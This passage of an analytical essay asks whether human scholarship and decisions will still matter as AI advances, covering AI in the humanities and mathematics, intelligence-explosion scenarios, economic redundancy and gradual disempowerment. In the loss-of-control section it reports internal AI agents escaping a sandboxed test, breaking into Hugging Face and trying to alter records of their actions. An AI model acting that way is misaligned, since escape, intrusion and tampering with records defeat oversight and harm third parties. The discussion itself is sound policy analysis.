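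Which writing was considered better also depended heavily on who judged it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers' agreement about quality was only 0.12 even after the extra training, compared with 0.67 for the trained writers. Earlier experiments, which *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews, had mixed results for the same reason. Ordinary readers often preferred AI-written texts, in one case even to Shakespeare's, while literary experts preferred human ones.

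Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had chosen AI's work. Many said they could no longer trust their own taste. Some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it rather than for the quality of the text.

### The scholar's own understanding

That is close to Burnett's position. If the purpose of the humanities is for people to understand the past and themselves, AI can't do that for them, just as a trainer can't get fit for a client. This is a sound objection to the first premise, but it is a better reason for people to study the humanities than to do new research in them. Someone could come to understand self-command by reading an excellent history of it written by AI. A university that agreed with Burnett could keep all its teachers and stop paying for new archival research.

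It also depends on people wanting to understand. Burnett admits that "you can no longer make students do the reading or the writing", and concludes that teachers must give them work they want to do. The philosophy news site Daily Nous' post *Teaching Humanities in the AI Era* replies that small classes at Princeton are weak evidence about the more than 99% of American undergraduates outside elite universities. Many of these students are in classes of 40 to 240, have jobs, or want only the degree.

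In the comments under the post, a public university lecturer who teaches ethics to groups of 35 reported that students would do their own work when he asked them to set out their view of a flourishing life. But another reader warned that chatbots might have written some of Burnett's students' submissions from start to finish. Nobody in this exchange had measured how much the students learned.

### The human standpoint

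According to Oliver, the usual defence of the humanities is that people want to know what other people think. In one version, AI can't interpret well because it has never lived. *Hug the Robot?*, in Miller's Book Review, asks how anyone could teach AI to marvel at a great work when it has absorbed so many and hasn't marvelled yet. Klainerman argues that language models learn from finished works, without access to the act of imagination that produced them.

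The writing experiment counts against this version, since expert readers often preferred passages by a system with no life experience to draw on. Historians don't share the standpoint of the people they study either. Nobody alive read *Sense and Sensibility* when it was new, so scholars use documents to reconstruct what that was like, and AI can read those documents too.

A second version, which is harder to refute, holds that some statements are valuable because of who makes them. A woman who says that a novel changed how she saw her marriage is giving evidence about the novel that only a reader could give. The same sentence written by an AI about itself would be fiction, because the AI has no marriage.

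Oliver replies that this covers only some of what the humanities do. He writes of the use and import of "self-command" between 1750 and 1800, "I also just want to know the truth." He doubts that people will keep choosing to know less of the truth in order to learn it from a human. He is surely right about the use of the phrase, since a reader who wants to know how common it was has no reason to care who counted. But its import depends on an argument about what Smith and others meant, and someone who accepts AI's conclusion without following that argument has learned very little about Smith.

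In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". She recalls asking Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, at a 2023 conference how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks the word reduces being human to performing tasks and encourages people to undervalue their own agency. She agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to build unreliable AI into weapons and vital infrastructure.

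Vallor is right that the word "superhuman" misleads on its own. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication, but nobody thinks it is more than human. It is clearer to say which tasks a system does better than people. But this distinction does little to protect scholars from being outperformed, because a system that feels nothing could still write a better history of self-command than they could.

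### Deciding what AI is for

*AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, written by a historian, argues that AI needs the humanities. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025, the company first tried to fix the problem by changing the model's instructions, written in English, rather than its code. The historian also used AI to build a classroom game about an apothecary in Mexico City in the 1680s. In one session, the apothecary sailed to England, where Isaac Newton gladly had her in for tea. Recognizing the error required knowing that Newton was a famous recluse.

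Both stories show that humanistic knowledge is useful, but they don't show that only people can supply it. A better model could rewrite its own instructions or keep Newton's door shut.

Choosing a purpose is different from having knowledge. AI might predict how a school's pupils would turn out if they read more novels and did less coding, but however accurate the prediction, someone still has to judge which result is better. Even the second premise of the irrelevance argument, that AI's work will be "better", relies on such a judgment. This reply therefore succeeds, while the others succeed only in part, but it gives professional scholars no special authority, because everyone has a stake in what AI is for. Whether people's choices take effect also depends on who controls the technology.

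### What mathematicians say is left

In mathematics, AI already does much of the central work better than people. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and at least ten in 2026, all with AI. In July AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers and had been open for more than 150 years.

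Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the reaction after OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow in September. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect to be "actually needed" to prove a theorem ever again. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that the students among them might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The audience was angry, and he couldn't get through a single slide without more questions.

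Many mathematicians have answered much as Burnett did. Just after OpenAI released its 722 papers, Hart (2026) wrote in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* that if mathematics is for proving theorems, it was a bad week to be a human mathematician. She thought the papers were largely correct but "appallingly written". Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. Thurston died in 2012, so this view predates AI's success in mathematics and wasn't invented as consolation for it.

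Klainerman says that people will still decide which questions matter and create the concepts that make the answers illuminating. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by connecting the question to the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof but still use Galois's ideas throughout mathematics.

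This is partly a prediction about what AI can't do, and it may be wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to produce new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible because it demoralises young mathematicians, but that isn't evidence that it is false. Thurston's view doesn't depend on who is right, because even if AI invented every new concept, people would still have to learn them to understand them.

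The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that mathematicians can know a result is true without understanding why. A computer has checked the proof's 17 million lines of code, but no human has read them. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Few mathematicians had doubted that the hypothesis was true. Pagel thinks the proof almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where in the proof to find them.

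### Fields without checkable proofs

Oliver expects people to keep a bigger role in the humanities than in mathematics, and he expects the relative status of the humanities to rise as a result. How far he is right depends on the kind of question being studied, since fields such as history and literature include several kinds.

| Question | How someone could check an answer |
|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | A computer checks every step of the proof |
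| How often did writers use "self-command" between 1750 and 1800? | Search the digitised texts and read each example, though undigitised ones may differ |
| Did Smith's idea of self-command influence Jane Austen? | Compare the texts and weigh the evidence, though experts may still disagree |
| Why does Newland Archer send yellow roses in Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*? | Reread the novel and see whether the explanation makes better sense of it |
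| Which novels should students read? | Nothing settles it without a view of what education is for |

Further down the table, AI gets less of the automatic feedback that helped it master mathematics, and an unread answer is worth less. Mathematicians can rely on the Riemann hypothesis in their own proofs without reading Claude's proof of it, but an interpretation of the roses is meant to change how people read the book, so it accomplishes nothing if no one reads it.

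The lack of a reliable check could also harm human scholars. A publisher can't prove that a historian's book is better than one written by AI, and general readers hardly agree about the quality of even 450-word passages. Publishers and universities could therefore replace scholars with AI that does worse work and not notice for years, whereas in mathematics a computer check would catch a false proof.

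If people are to judge AI's work, some of them need the training to do it. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* describes a Royal Society meeting where the mathematician Ben Green spoke of a possible golden age but warned that "much of what we value is under threat." Training is among the things at risk because, as Klainerman points out, doctoral students have usually begun by understanding and extending other people's results, and AI can now do much of this for them. The same risk exists in history, where a scholar who has never spent weeks in an archive will find it hard to tell whether AI has searched one well.

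Oliver's habits suggest a partial remedy. He mostly uses Claude to find things to read, and he says he looks at more scholarly papers than he would without it.

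## Whether human decisions would still matter

Training people to judge AI's work is worthwhile only if their judgements still affect what happens. In September 2026 a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a white paper in which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned that people might soon lose much of their ability to steer AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity.

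### The white paper's scenario

Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. If AI matched the best of them and cost about as much to run as current models, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the computers it already owns. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that in one of the paper's scenarios, a year's worth of advances would take weeks.

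Dong (2026) gives the calculation in *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Chan and colleagues estimate the returns to research at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on past progress in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

The basic model of automated research gives a similar figure. If β is 1 and software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, progress becomes ten times as fast after 0.9/((r − 1) × ln 3) years.

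| Returns to research (r) | Time until software progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never |
| 1.2 | 4.1 years |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 11 months |

The 18-month figure therefore fits the middle of the range. Other estimates of r for language models are close to 1, which would make the acceleration much slower or rule it out.

Chan and colleagues say that an explosion is far from certain and that the evidence does not yet show one under way. They name obstacles that also appear in the economic models: scarce chips, slow steps such as training, and improvements that get harder to find. They add that good human-made training data may run short after 2028.

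Training time is an especially serious problem for the five-week scenario. A frontier training run can last three months or more, long enough for two and a half years' worth of progress at ten times today's pace. For the scenario to work, either training runs would have to become much shorter, or most of the progress would have to come from changes that don't require a new run.

The white paper's proposals fall into three groups:

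- **Visibility.** Governments should place auditors inside AI companies and make the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending.
- **Control over the pace.** Governments should set safety requirements and possibly a speed limit on gains in capability, keep automated research on isolated networks, and build the means to shut down dangerous experiments. They should also develop ways to verify international agreements, so that a country can slow down without fear of falling behind.
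- **Preparation.** Governments should make emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass job losses and loss of control over AI, and give citizens the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of it.

These measures could take years to put in place, while the explosion might last months. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." This warning implies that human decisions matter a great deal beforehand, though people sometimes read such warnings as fatalism.

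### Four routes to irrelevance

Human decisions could stop mattering in at least four ways:

- **Loss of control.** AI systems act against people's wishes, and people can't stop them.
- **Economic redundancy.** Machines can do all the work that the economy needs, so people lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.
- **Voluntary delegation.** People hand decisions to AI because it decides better or faster.
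- **Being overtaken.** People still act, but AI later does the same things so much better that their efforts make no lasting difference.

People can lose economic importance without losing political power, or the reverse. Most retired people earn no wages, but they still vote. A government could let AI decide its whole budget while human workers were still in great demand.

An incident at OpenAI is a small example of people losing control of AI. About 1,200 of the company's internal AI agents were supposed to carry out a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment. Dong reports that they coordinated on a temporary message board, got onto the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models, which shows that people could still intervene. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems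 might keep running on computers outside the company's control, where a pause would not stop them.

Loss of control is the most complete form of human irrelevance, but it depends heavily on people's earlier choices about what goals to train into a system, how thoroughly to test it and when to connect it to the outside world. A decision to skip a test, for example, would matter greatly if it allowed the system to escape.

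### What people would earn

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models economic redundancy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't have to increase and might include hospitality, literature and academic economics.

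His argument runs as follows:

1. If only people did some bottleneck work, it would hold back the whole economy as computing power grew. Its price would rise until automating it paid off, so machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work.
2. A person who does a job then saves the computing power that a machine would have needed for it. The person is worth exactly that much computing power.
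3. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is Y = A × (Q + H). Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from each unit.
4. A worker's wage is A multiplied by the computing power needed to replace that worker, so it stops rising when Q rises.
5. Labour's share of total income is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows.

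Supplementary work offers no escape. If its wages rose above the cost of computing, employers would automate it too.

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴. If replacing one person takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, Kurzweil's figure for the brain, then H, the total for ten billion people, is 10²⁶. The table shows output in multiples of the wage, assuming that the technology to automate every job already exists.

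| World computing power (operations per second) | Wage | Output per person | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (today) | 1 | 1.00001 | 99.999% |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 10²⁸ | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 10⁵⁴ | 1 | 10²⁸ | almost zero |

With today's computers, people would still do nearly all the work, because there would be far too few machines to replace them. If computing power doubled every seven months, as the stock of AI chips has since 2022, labour's share would fall to half in about ten years. More efficient software would make this happen sooner. If replacing each person took only a thousandth as much computing power, labour's share would fall to half when total computing power reached 10²³.

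In this model, wages no longer rise with the economy, though Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before AGI. Fortune, in its account of the paper, distinguishes surviving automation from sharing in the growth that follows.

The weakest assumption may be that computing power can replace everything people do. Restrepo answers the objection that patients want a human therapist by saying that few would insist on one if they could have a tireless team of superhuman experts. That is plausible for therapy, but less so for football or a wedding, where people care who takes part. If people always spent 20% of their income on things that only humans can provide, labour's share of income would never fall below 20%.

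Restrepo's model also contains no singularity, even when AI does all the scientific research. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, which leaves out the feedback loop in which higher output pays for more chips. His result is therefore weak evidence against a singularity, though it shows that people could become economically redundant without one.

People whose work was no longer needed could also keep some power by owning the computers, because the owners would receive most of the income. If citizens owned a large share, perhaps through a public fund, they could still decide what the economy produced. That share would be easier to win while employers still needed their work.

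### Having nothing that needs doing

People with plenty of money and secure political rights might still feel irrelevant. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if AI had solved the world's practical problems and everyone shared in the benefits. He distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which nobody needs to work for a living, from "deep redundancy", in which effort in private life is unnecessary too. For example, a drug might keep people as fit as exercise does, and a robot might raise a child better than its parents could.

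Bostrom thinks people living such lives could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A machine could drop the ball in the hole for them, but then they would not be playing golf. Some other purposes, such as keeping a promise, can only be fulfilled by a particular person.

This is a good answer to the worry about meaning, but it doesn't restore people's influence over the world, because a golf score changes very little outside the game. Bostrom also begins with a world in which things have gone well, so whether anyone ever faces deep redundancy depends on decisions people have yet to make.

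### Losing influence without an explosion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and AI systems never plot against them. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%.

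AI could weaken both kinds of influence through a series of ordinary decisions:

1. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that insist on close human oversight.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and have less reason to listen to citizens.
3. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.
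4. Employers and students expect further automation and invest less in human skills, which makes people still easier to replace.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while the share that people direct falls from 100% to 10%. People have lost most of their relative influence, but they direct twice as much production as before. The supply of land doesn't grow with the economy, though, and if companies run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, people could struggle to afford food and housing in a very rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

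Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison. Many governments that live on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's dependence on taxing work, if people build them first. The example is only partly reassuring, because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it.

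*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption because workers who lose their jobs can still vote for some time, and they could vote to tax AI or slow it down. Communities in the United States have already stopped data centres.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make such resistance difficult, because people who refuse to use AI fall behind those who use it. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The outcome depends largely on whether countries can agree on limits before their citizens lose the power to demand them. Slow change gives people more time to reach an agreement than an intelligence explosion would, but there is no obvious moment to act.

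### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly disagreed about whether people should voluntarily hand decisions over to AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios article, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

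Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

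Amodei's distinction is clear in his own example, where the passenger still chooses the destination, but it becomes less clear as AI takes on more tasks. An AI might decide which hospital patients to treat first, which families get a mortgage and which roads a city repairs. People set the goal of each task, but together these decisions make up a large part of governing. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore advance far without anyone choosing to surrender power.

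People can delegate a decision and still control it if they can notice mistakes and take the decision back. A formal right to overrule AI doesn't ensure that they can. If an AI makes ten million decisions a day and officials have time to check a hundred, they see one in 100,000. Officials may also lose the skill to judge the decisions they check.

There are also good reasons to delegate decisions to AI. If an AI diagnoses illness more accurately than doctors do, patients may die because a hospital insists that a doctor make the final decision. Choices about aims are harder, such as how much to spend on the old and the young. Everyone in the dispute publicly supports human control, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which decisions people should keep.

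### MacAskill and Moorhouse on early choices

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse think that the prospect of an intelligence explosion makes some present decisions more important. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they oppose an "all or nothing" view that they consider common among people who expect superintelligence. On that view, everything depends on alignment (getting AI to do what people want), because people lose power for ever if it fails and AI solves all the other problems if it succeeds.

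In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that timeline, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the White House had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. Technology would speed up more than human decision-making, so leaders would have to make larger decisions with less time to think.

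Some of those decisions could lead to lock-in, a state in which institutions or values become very hard to change. Suppose a small group uses AI to take over a government. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, but this group might need only machines that obey. Later AI could be able to restore democracy, but the group would control it. Such a mistake could last for centuries, whereas a bad government that voters can remove at the next election might last only four years.

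This argument requires that people can influence which institutions last, but it doesn't require lock-in to be certain. If every path led to the same permanent outcome, lock-in would make present choices matter less.

### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some problems to later AI. Their test comes down to three questions:

1. Will the problem do serious or lasting harm before AI can deal with it?
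2. Will the best chance to solve it disappear before then?
3. Could work today make AI's help arrive sooner, improve it or give more people access to it?

If the answers are no, the work can wait.

The search for new drugs by hand can mostly be left to later AI, but it still has some value because patients are suffering now. If a team finds a drug in 2027 that AI would have found in 2030, patients get it three years earlier. After that, the team's contribution is small compared with AI's discoveries. If the team doesn't search now, the same molecule will still be there to find later. The third question points to better uses of the team's time, such as collecting good data for AI to learn from.

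An agreement to share power can't be delayed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning everything, the two countries are considering an 80–20 split, and the value of a share is proportional to the square root of its size, because the first part of a vast fortune is worth more than the last.

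| | Value to the leader | Value to the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Before the race ends, with no deal | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Before the race ends, with the split | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| After the leader has won, with no deal | 1 | 0 |
| After the leader has won, with the split | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Before the race ends, both countries gain from the deal to share because neither knows which will win. Once one has won, it would lose by sharing and has no reason to agree. A superintelligent adviser could not restore the uncertainty that made the deal attractive to both.

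The winner would also have a reason to break a deal it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible, though they think AI could help. The most urgent work may therefore be finding ways to verify and enforce an agreement, which the white paper also recommends.

Machine-learning researchers can now refuse to work for companies that behave irresponsibly, which gives them power because the companies need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the researchers form a union to use this power together, because most of it will disappear once AI can do their jobs.

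The test is hard to apply because it requires people to know roughly when AI will acquire each ability, and most forecasters have been bad at predicting this. Acting early can also cause the lock-in that people want to avoid, if they write poor rules into a lasting treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by suggesting temporary rules, or rules that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins.

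### Why "nothing we do now matters" doesn't follow

What people do now could still matter even if the singularity hypothesis is entirely right that an intelligence explosion is near, that nobody can predict the world afterwards, and that people will then have no influence. A person can't act after death, but the will they wrote beforehand can make a great difference to their heirs.

To reach the fatalistic conclusion, someone has to add all of these premises:

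| Added premise | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can prevent, delay or reshape the explosion | People supply the money, chips and electricity, and OpenAI has already paused training |
| The result will be the same whatever goals AI has and whoever controls it | An AI that cares about people would produce a very different world from one that doesn't |
| Later AI will undo or surpass everything that people do now | This is roughly true of searching for drugs by hand, but not of a seizure of power or a human extinction |
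| What happens before and during the transition doesn't matter in itself | A patient cured in 2027 gains years of life, whatever happens in 2030 |

The premises are separate claims, and the conclusion does not follow without all of them. The last is the least plausible, because it would also imply that most of human history was pointless.

A more modest fatalist might say that actions matter but nobody can tell which ones help. This would follow only if people could make no predictions useful enough to act on, and Vinge's arguments don't establish that.

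Uncertainty about which actions will help is a reason to avoid irreversible ones. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a "Freedom of Action" strategy proposed by the research organisation RAND. Because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. For example, it could fund ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements before deciding whether to slow AI down.

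Some people may also mean that their own choices make no difference, even if those of presidents and chief executives do. Most individuals do have almost no influence on the course of AI, just as they have almost none on national elections. But a small chance of affecting something very large can still be worth taking. If the outcome could become locked in, meaning very hard to reverse, the effect could last much longer than that of an ordinary vote.
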